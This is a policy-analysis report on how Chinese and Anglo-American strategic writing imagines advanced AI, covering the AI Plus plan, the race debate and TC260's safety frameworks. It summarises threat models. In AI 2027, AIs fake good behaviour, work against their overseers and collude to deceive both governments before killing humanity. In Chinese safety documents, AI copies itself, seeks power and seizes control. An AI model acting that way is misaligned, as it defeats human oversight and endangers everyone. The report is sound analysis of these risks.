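# How Chinese, Indian and European strategic writing imagines the future of advanced AI

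## What is compared, and the Anglo-American account of AI's future

Strategic literature on artificial intelligence is what governments, think tanks and scholars write to guide a state's long-term choices about the technology. It includes national plans, laws, safety frameworks, military essays and scenario reports. China, India and Europe each produce a good deal of it, but international discussion of AI's future relies mostly on an account that researchers, philosophers and company founders developed in the United States and Britain. In that account, AI becomes as capable as people, then far more capable, and the main questions are who gets there first and whether people stay in charge. Chinese, Indian and European writers know this account. Some adopt it, some dispute it, and many write as though other questions mattered more.

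### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of commissioned papers from the American research organisation RAND, imposed no definition on its contributors. Most of them described a system that does a broad range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Autonomy matters because a very good tool that waits for instructions raises fewer of the worries below. The usual Chinese term for AGI adds a further difficulty because it can also mean "general-purpose AI".

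Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would follow if AI systems improved AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People could lose control of an AI system and survive. An existential risk could also arise without loss of control, for example if a terrorist threatened everyone with a virus engineered with the help of an AI that did exactly as he asked.

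Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of AI through an economy, as opposed to advances at the frontier, and a country can do well at one and badly at the other. AI sovereignty is a state's ability to build, run or choose AI systems without depending on a foreign power.

### The Anglo-American account, step by step

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the British writers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), gives the most careful statement of the first steps. By their estimate, running a model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the stock of chips available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends allow the "population" of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Their claim that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster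 than humanity's compares these growth rates, 2,400% a year against 4%, rather than the current amounts of labour. The gap hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI does as much as people do, which they think is likely within two decades and quite possibly within one, total research effort begins to grow at the AI rate.

Research effort has diminishing returns, because easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard growth model and find that a century of progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade. Their conservative case, which assumes that training runs stop growing and AI does not improve itself, yields a ten-million-fold rise. They concede that drug trials and laboratory equipment will not speed up the way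 thinking does, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative case still exceeds. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless governments agree to slow down. But their allowance for physical bottlenecks is an assumption, and a sceptic who thinks experiments are the real constraint will want it to be much larger.

Self-improvement would make all this faster. Suppose that each doubling of research effort produces *r* doublings in the performance of AI software. If *r* is above 1, better AI does more research, which makes still better AI, and progress accelerates even without new chips, whereas if *r* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse think evidence from various kinds of software suggests that *r* is above 1, but they put the chance of an accelerating loop at only about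 even.

The account then describes two dangers. The first is that people lose control of AI. Developers now correct AI systems by spotting bad behaviour and training against it. This stops working once a system can act in ways its overseers cannot follow, or can fake good behaviour until it is powerful enough not to need them. The second danger is that AI systems remain obedient but the wrong people control them. A ruler with an automated army no longer needs the loyalty of soldiers. A leading country or company could take control of minerals, chips and energy sites before others see their value, and if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead widens even when everyone follows the same growth path. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper partly to stress this second danger, because some colleagues treat control of the AI itself as the whole problem. One of their remedies is to spread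 data centres and the chip supply chain "across democratic countries", which leaves out China, as readers in Beijing will notice.

*AI 2027* turns the same argument into a month-by-month story. The AI Futures Project, a small American group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 this makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder" and progress is 4 times as fast. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September, when the company has a system that beats any human at AI research. Superintelligence arrives in December. Meanwhile China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, merges its laboratories into one national effort and steals an OpenBrain model.

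In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that the newest system is working against them, while the Chinese are two months behind. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings. In the slowdown ending, people remain in control. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. China's leader, now frightened himself, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, but the President turns him down because America is winning. The American and Chinese systems then strike a bargain with each other, present it to both governments as a peace deal, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

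Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less likely. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found the world moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The section on China did worst. The reviewers found no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies or put computing power above everything else, and added that they "aren't China experts". The scenario's extrapolation of technical trends has therefore held up, but not its guess about how the Chinese government thinks.

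Accepting this account does not commit anyone to racing, although people often use it to argue for racing. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Its preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and extinction. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the first signatories, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Like the companies they want to stop, the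 signatories believe that engineers may well build superintelligence soon.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since also come to favour slowing AI development. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario. Speculative writing rarely reaches such senior readers, which is one reason strategists elsewhere have to take the scenario into account whether or not they believe it.

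### Dissent in America and Britain

Many Americans and Britons reject the account. The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and calls it transformative but not "a separate species". In slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns the method into products such as an AI code editor, and from diffusion, in which people adopt the products and slowly reorganise their work around them. On this view, diffusion determines the pace of change, and a jump in laboratory capability does not by itself transform an economy or give anyone global dominance. The blogger dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the emphasis on diffusion follows a 2024 book by the political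 scientist Jeffrey Ding on how great powers rise.

Critics answered that gradual effects at the start are weak evidence about what comes later. One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, concludes that the United States, "and the West broadly", must keep control of the technology's direction. The two camps mainly disagree about whether AI can also take over the slow parts of the process, such as running experiments and reorganising firms. If it can, diffusion no longer slows AI's effects.

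Security scholars dispute a different step, the decisive lead. James Fearon, one of the RAND contributors (Kreps and colleagues), argues that no AI will let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys and backup delivery systems. Karl Mueller replies in effect that this may not help, because a government might strike first if it merely fears that a rival is close to such a capability. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer than a long murky one, while Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. "Anglo-American framing" therefore refers to the position these writers debate, which not all of them hold.

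### Reading a strategic text

A law binds people and carries penalties. A plan from China's State Council, the country's cabinet, tells ministries and provinces what to work on, though it may leave them wide freedom in how. An article in a Communist Party journal shows which ideas the leadership is willing to see in print, so it carries more weight than an opinion but less than a decision. A think tank attached to a ministry may be floating a proposal for its patrons or competing for their attention. A professor's essay represents only the professor's views. English-language commentary often quotes all of these as "China says" or "Europe believes", and translation makes the mistake worse because a foreign reader can seldom see who issued the text. A source's funding is also relevant. The RAND programme behind the volume on the AGI race lists gifts from or through Open Philanthropy and Jaan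 Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on extreme AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

What a document omits is harder to interpret than what it says. An author may leave out extinction because a censor would object, because the genre has no place for it (as in an industrial plan), or because the idea doesn't interest him. *AI 2027* could portray a gullible American president, but a Chinese author would struggle to publish the equivalent about the General Secretary. The absence of Chinese scenarios in which the leadership blunders into catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that nobody in Beijing has imagined one. The best check is whether the same institution, or people close to it, raise the subject in another kind of document.

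The concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, from the study of science and technology, helps describe what the texts do contain. The Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff defined it as a vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that a society shares, its institutions keep stable and its leaders act out in public. She and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as containing a dangerous force, while South Korean officials presented the atom as a means of national development. In *Talking AI into Being*, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach later applied the concept to the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive but attached quite different national futures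 to it. They also stressed that such talk has effects because money and laws follow it. The concept suits a government plan better than a lone scholar's warning because it concerns futures that people want and institutions support.

### Four questions and three labels

This report compares the documents on four points: the endpoint the author expects, when they expect it, which risks they rank first, and what they leave out. In the Anglo-American account, the endpoint is superintelligence, arriving within years or at most a couple of decades, and the top risks are loss of control and concentrated power. Nearly every country except the United States and China is missing. In *AI 2027*, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India appears only as one of the governments that join them.

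"Chinese", "Indian" and "European" are labels of convenience. Chinese ministries, companies, officers and academics disagree about how far AI will go. Indian writers dispute whether extreme risks deserve a poor country's attention at all, and the European Union's institutions, its member states and the continent's think tanks do not share one forecast. Broader labels such as "Western" hide even more disagreement. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts a Western habit of framing AI as a risk with a Chinese habit of framing it as a national mission. Official documents do differ in tone in this way, but the commentary compares a non-binding White House paper from 2022 and a binding EU law with a Chinese development plan, so part of the difference comes from the type of document. It also groups Washington with Brussels, although they often disagree about AI.

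This report groups Britain with the United States. Britain left the EU in 2020, before the bloc adopted its AI law, so that law has never applied within Britain, and much of the thinking about superintelligence and existential risk developed in Oxford and London. Britain shares the American framing but is not an equal partner in the future that American writers describe. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external deployment only, so the British learn nothing about the system it is running internally.

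## Whether China is racing to AGI: the AI Plus plan and its readers

Beijing's main published plan for AI is about getting people and firms to use the technology, and it does not contain the Chinese term for AGI. Many people in Washington believe that China's government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. The plan alone does not settle whether they are right, because other Chinese documents mention AGI, or seem to, several Chinese company leaders want to build it, and outsiders know little about what the Party's leaders discuss among themselves.

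### What the AI Plus plan asks for

In August 2025 China's State Council sent every province and ministry its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called the AI Plus plan. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. By 2027 the State Council wants AI broadly integrated into all six and the "penetration rate" of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) above 70%. The target for 2030 is a rate above 90%, with AI a major source of economic growth. By 2035 the plan aims for China to have fully entered a new stage of economic and social life built around AI, in support of the Party's wider goal of "socialist modernization".

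The percentages are easy to misread. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) gave the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy, which would be a far greater change than widespread use of smart devices. The devices on the State Council's list include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. Nine people in ten could own an AI phone while most factories worked much as before. The State Council also didn't specify whether the rate refers to people, households, firms or devices sold, and officials who get to choose will find the target easier to meet. Some already want to beat it. The Chongqing Municipal Government's action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), moves the 70% target forward to 2026 and sets 80% for 2027.

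Together, the plan's measures give a fairly detailed picture of the society of 2035, though no single passage describes it. Children study with AI learning partners and virtual teachers that adapt to each of them. Everyone has an AI health assistant, and local clinics use AI to help with diagnosis. Robots and agents take on work that is dangerous or hard to staff, and AI keeps old people company. Officials use AI to anticipate which services people need, to process paperwork, and to police both the streets and the internet. One measure calls for a public-safety system that takes in "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". The plan repeatedly calls this arrangement "human-computer coordination". AI is everywhere in this society, but as an assistant, and none of these uses requires a system smarter than the people it serves.

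The risks the State Council lists are just as close to everyday use. The last of the plan's fourteen points covers models whose workings nobody can inspect, models that state falsehoods as fact, and algorithms that discriminate. In an earlier passage, the State Council tells officials to assess AI's effect on employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. Loss of control is not on the list, although other official Chinese documents warn of it.

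The Chinese original of the plan, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), never uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean AGI. But besides promoting adoption, the plan includes measures for AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration", meaning that researchers should pursue more than one method. Most of these measures would be unnecessary if the government only wanted to make cheap AI assistants widely available.

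### From the 2017 plan to the five-year plan

The State Council used to write about AI more as a contest. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The plan was also freer in describing what machines might become. Its research goals included a blend of human and machine intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and "superhuman sensing".

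The 2017 targets therefore measure China's rank and the size of an industry, while the 2025 targets measure how many people use the products. In 2017 the aim for 2030 was also to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, keeps the military metaphor, but in the Chinese text released by Xinhua, the state news agency, the heights to seize are those of AI's *industrial application* (人工智能产业应用制高点). Chinese planners still think they are competing, but now over the use of AI in industry.

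In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in its predecessor. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) nonetheless found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both are right, because the plan mentions AI often but mostly as something to install in hospitals, power grids and government offices. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* also concluded that Beijing prioritises broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

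The passages on computing power are the most cautious, and they look more like sensible management than a crash programme. In EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government will conduct "feasibility studies" for ultra-large clusters and let suitable regions expand their computing capacity "moderately". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks the planners want to get more out of the chips China already has. Local officials had built data centres to hit targets without checking for demand or electricity, and Chinese organisations use shared cloud services much less than American ones (about 28% against 60%), so many scarce chips sit in small, inefficient installations.

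### One phrase, two translations

The five-year plan contains the phrase that the AI Plus plan lacks. A sentence about technologies to encourage, including agents and "embodied" AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot), ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general artificial-intelligence development paths". *Tongyong* (通用) means "general" or "general-purpose", and the full term 通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese name for AGI.

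If the term means AGI, China's central government has told researchers to look for a way to build human-level machines. If it means general-purpose AI, the government wants software with many uses, which is another instruction to spread AI through the economy. Whether an American official finds evidence for or against a race therefore depends on how the term is translated.

Specialists in the same DigiChina forum translated the term both ways. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote "artificial general intelligence". The writer Johanna Costigan wrote "general-purpose AI" and argued that the Chinese term is about the range of uses, whereas American definitions are about resemblance to human intelligence. The plan's next sentence supports her case, because it calls for *tongyong* large models and industry-specific ones to develop side by side, and there *tongyong* can only mean "general-purpose".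 EUCLERA's translator switched from "general AI" in the first sentence to "general-purpose" in the second, so a reader of the English cannot see that the Chinese word is the same.

The AGI reading is probably still the better one. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, and it would be odd to "explore paths" to a product that is already on the market. The clause also comes at the end of a list of research directions, and Beijing's city government used nearly the same words in 2023 for work on embodied and brain-inspired systems. The government also pledges to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", a firmer verb than "explore", in the plan's box on brain science, which people on both sides of the dispute have mostly overlooked.

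So Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) had good grounds for calling this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the mention takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the planners don't understand what they are writing about. A simpler explanation is that they think AGI is some way off. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI at all.

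### Where the race claim came from

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American claim that China is racing to AGI to 2017, when the State Council's first AI plan alarmed the American technology and defence industries. That year Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

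In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, some of its officials became convinced that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. If they were right, it mattered a great deal whether China was trying to build AGI, and officials had a strong reason to assume that it was.

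The best-known official version came on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first, the trade publication MeriTalk reported, was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This would be an American version of the supposed Chinese project in Altman's pitch. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

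The commissioners' public explanations contained little about China's plans. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to move first, through contracts with AI companies. Jacob Helberg argued from history that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Neither argument depends on China having an AGI programme. The Reuters passage in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes* shows that Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces.

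Companies have used the claim for many purposes. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its proposals to the Trump administration for a national AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as one reason both to build data centres faster and to loosen copyright. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on the "open secret" that attaching China's name to a proposal gets it through Washington.

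Lobbying explains why the claim spread, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The industry also hasn't lobbied for a single position. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, opposes export controls that the AI developer Anthropic supports. Several of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy received money from Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. American officials no longer agree on what winning the race would mean. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. His colleague David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and by that definition the two governments want much the same thing.

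### Whether AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, makes the fullest argument that China is serious about AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the Party pursues breakthroughs and adoption together, and that people who call its policy "pragmatic" have noticed only the adoption. In his account, adoption brings growth and popular support, and breakthroughs give China AI that no foreign power can withhold.

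His best evidence is institutional. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. In 2023 the city issued measures on computing power, training data and tests for AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for "general AI", the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice dividing AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired branches. The same month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the opportunity in AI and win the advantage. This activity suggests that the state is interested in AGI, though some of it may owe more to the ambiguity of the term. For example, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition for more than 120 enterprises alongside the launch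 of a centre for combining AI with industry, and the entrants were probably applying existing models.

Johnson's evidence from the central government's documents is weaker. He quotes a June 2025 instruction from the industry ministry to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models", and concludes that AGI is now part of national industrial strategy. But that phrase distinguishes general-purpose products from specialised ones, as the five-year plan also does. He treats the AI Plus plan's agents and smart devices as "applied AGI", a term the State Council did not use. He also finds AGI in the State Council's 2017 plan, in a phrase he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's translation has "common AI" there, in a list of research topics about big data. Johnson also contradicts this reading later in the paper,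 where he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

The argument that adoption and AGI are one strategy has a deeper problem. If installing AI in a factory counts as pursuing AGI, then almost any AI policy would confirm Johnson's thesis, even one written by people who had never thought about AGI.

On the other side, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" in 2025. He worries that Americans who believe in it will bring it about. The Transformer article draws on a paper that he co-wrote with its author and editor, so the two are not independent sources. They note that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Party takes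 an instrumental view of technology, asking what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals five years from now. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise calls the race story powerful but misleading.

The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, but this is only weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it, since a plan for adoption has little reason to mention AGI. The government's use of scarce resources is better evidence. It has made no coordinated effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI on the American model would require. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the same commission that called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, reports that the government has also pressed AI companies to use Chinese chips. If its top priority were being first, it would let its laboratories train on the best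 chips they could get, but it has accepted some delay in return for independence from foreign chips.

Much of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and pay for research on it. To show that China is racing, he would also need evidence that its leaders think AGI is near, that they expect the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage, and that they will sacrifice other goals to build it first. He offers little evidence for any of these.

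Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, find that Chinese state institutes are pursuing AGI by several routes at once, including some that American companies neglect. This view fits most of the facts. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to general intelligence. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), think a general AI must have a body and act in the physical world. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's analysis for the German think tank MERICS, lists robots and brain-computer interfaces among the planners' big bets. A ministry can therefore fund humanoid robots as industrial policy while the scientists who build them see them as a step towards AGI. Americans who look only for giant data centres could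 miss China's AGI research.

### Company ambitions and the shortage of chips

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI as American ones do. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI is a certainty and that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and the head of Zhipu, another leading developer, have both said they hope to create AGI. Johnson takes Wu's statement as a sign of what "the Party-state now views" as attainable. The statement is better evidence about Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and gains if customers expect AI to keep growing. Costigan seems closer to the truth in saying that officials let founders talk about AGI but use slogans and subsidies to make clear that it should not become the country's only approach to AI.

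The companies also have far less money than their American rivals. When Transformer made the comparison, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chips are also scarce. In August 2026 China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, acknowledged that China's computing supply was still insufficient and that the country was still catching up in some technologies. The paper argued that the global contest had moved from model performance to whole industrial ecosystems, a view that suits a country in that position but may also be correct.

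The shortage has not kept Chinese models out of the top tier. Caixin Global counted seven among the world's 28 most capable in March 2026. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain this. USCC reports accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have done it on a large scale. Distillation lets a developer stay close behind the leader cheaply, but it offers no direct way to get ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

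Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, writing in February 2026, concluded that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". He attributes this to limits on what industry can do and to Beijing's policy focus. It is hard to say how much each contributes, which is the main weakness in the case that China is not racing to AGI, because a country that cannot get enough chips will concentrate on efficiency and adoption whether or not its leaders want AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that betting everything on scale would not make sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. If Chinese factories begin to make advanced chips in quantity, the leadership will have a real choice, and its decision will be better evidence of its aims than any plan it has published so far.

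The State Council's AI Plus plan calls for AI to accelerate scientific discovery and product development, but it does not mention AI systems designing their successors, the recursive self-improvement that drives acceleration in the Anglo-American account. A draft local plan for 2026–2030, the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划*, comes closer, with a section headed "accelerate the endogenous evolution of agents" (加快智能体内生进化). The phrase suggests agents that improve through their own operation, but that could be as modest as an assistant learning from its mistakes. The section appears beside other routine infrastructure in a chapter on computing power, data and models.

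### What public documents cannot show

All of this evidence comes from public sources, and China does not publish its most sensitive decisions. The defence publisher Janes reads the five-year plan as prioritising "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. The plan is too general to show what the armed forces are building, or whether anyone has told them to prepare for AGI. An essay in the military's own newspaper shows that AGI can be discussed there, and the scholar Di Dongsheng has written about superintelligence, but neither text commits the leadership to anything.

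Even less is known about the Party's internal debates. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a briefing for senior officials, a kind of text that rarely reaches outsiders. The briefing begins like a textbook, with the founding of the field in 1956 and a list of countries that have AI strategies. It shows what somebody thought the officials needed to hear, but what they concluded and said to one another afterwards might be quite different.

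A secret programme that followed the American approach would be hard to hide for long. It would need enormous numbers of scarce chips, and foreign analysts would probably notice if the state pulled the best engineers and hardware out of Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies. The AI Futures Project's reviewers saw no sign of this in the summer of 2026. But work on brain-inspired or embodied systems might need much less computing power, and a programme of that kind could grow for years inside ordinary state institutes before anyone abroad understood its purpose.

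## Loss of control in China's official safety documents

The State Council left loss of control out of the AI Plus plan, but China's main technical document on AI risk has included it since September 2024. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework that month under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). New versions in September 2025 and September 2026 each described the danger more specifically. By November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal had printed a warning about human survival. The measures officials propose have changed less than their descriptions of the risk.

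All these texts are about *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The word covers both an engineer's work to stop a robot arm from hitting people and the Ministry of State Security's work to catch spies. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to prevent models from injuring their users, leaking secrets, escaping from their developers or criticising the Party. English translators usually choose "safety", which makes the texts seem closer to American AI researchers' writing than they are.

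### One passage in three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are inherent in the technology or its supply chain, such as models whose reasoning nobody can trace, poisoned training data and foreign export restrictions on chips. The other half arise from use, including fake faces that fool recognition systems, help for amateurs who want to make biological weapons, and "cognitive warfare" by social media bots. The last entry, under "Ethical risks", is the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", which follows discrimination and the upheaval of traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

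The entry is a single sentence warning that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". This is close to the Anglo-American account of loss of control, except that TC260 includes self-awareness. Most American and British writers on the subject think a system could be dangerous without it. The Chinese wording is a little more guarded than the committee's English. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, renders the Chinese as something that "could not be ruled out".

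TC260 grouped risks by type and did not rank them, so loss of control's place at the end of the list doesn't show that the committee thought it least important. The table at the end of the document, which matches each risk with technical measures, is better evidence. It lists five measures for bad or poisoned training data and one for loss of control, which is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have efficient means of emergency control. This would help an engineer shut down a misbehaving system in a power station. It would do little about a model that copies itself out of its developer's laboratory, although the passage on loss of control describes self-replication.

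The same document also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, for faults in finance, energy or traffic systems after improper use or an outside attack. A self-driving car that swerves off the road would count. Chinese regulators' May 2026 guidelines on AI agents similarly list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software flaws. Searching Chinese documents for the phrase will therefore overstate their concern about runaway AI.

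The second version came out on 15 September 2025. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), research organisations and leading companies helped the government draft it. The passage now included a possible trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. The drafters also added a principle for the whole framework, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

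The leap fits awkwardly with the "agile governance" TC260 had set out a year earlier, in which officials would follow AI's development closely and adjust their measures as the risks changed. This works if the risks grow gradually, but a sudden leap might leave no time to adjust. If TC260 took its own scenario literally, it would want most of the precautions in place before the leap.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the framework's second version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on controlling content. They call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. They treat the framework as a record of what technical experts and policy advisers think, which is a narrower claim than saying China's leaders think it.

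The drafters of the third version believe AI progress has already begun to accelerate itself. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the document describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether it could exceed human control. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because its researchers describe it in other terms. Some now use the American term, and Chinese companies openly hope to achieve what TC260 wants watched. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

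TC260 had supplied an English text of the framework's first version, so the English edition of the third is no sign of a new audience, although Thorbecke takes it as evidence that Beijing wrote that version for Western readers. The timing is more suggestive, because Chinese officials had a reason that month to look responsible about AI. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered the release on 23 September under a headline about what the framework "tells us before Xi meets Trump". But officials had been developing the same passage for two years, so diplomacy can explain why they emphasized the idea better than why they had it.

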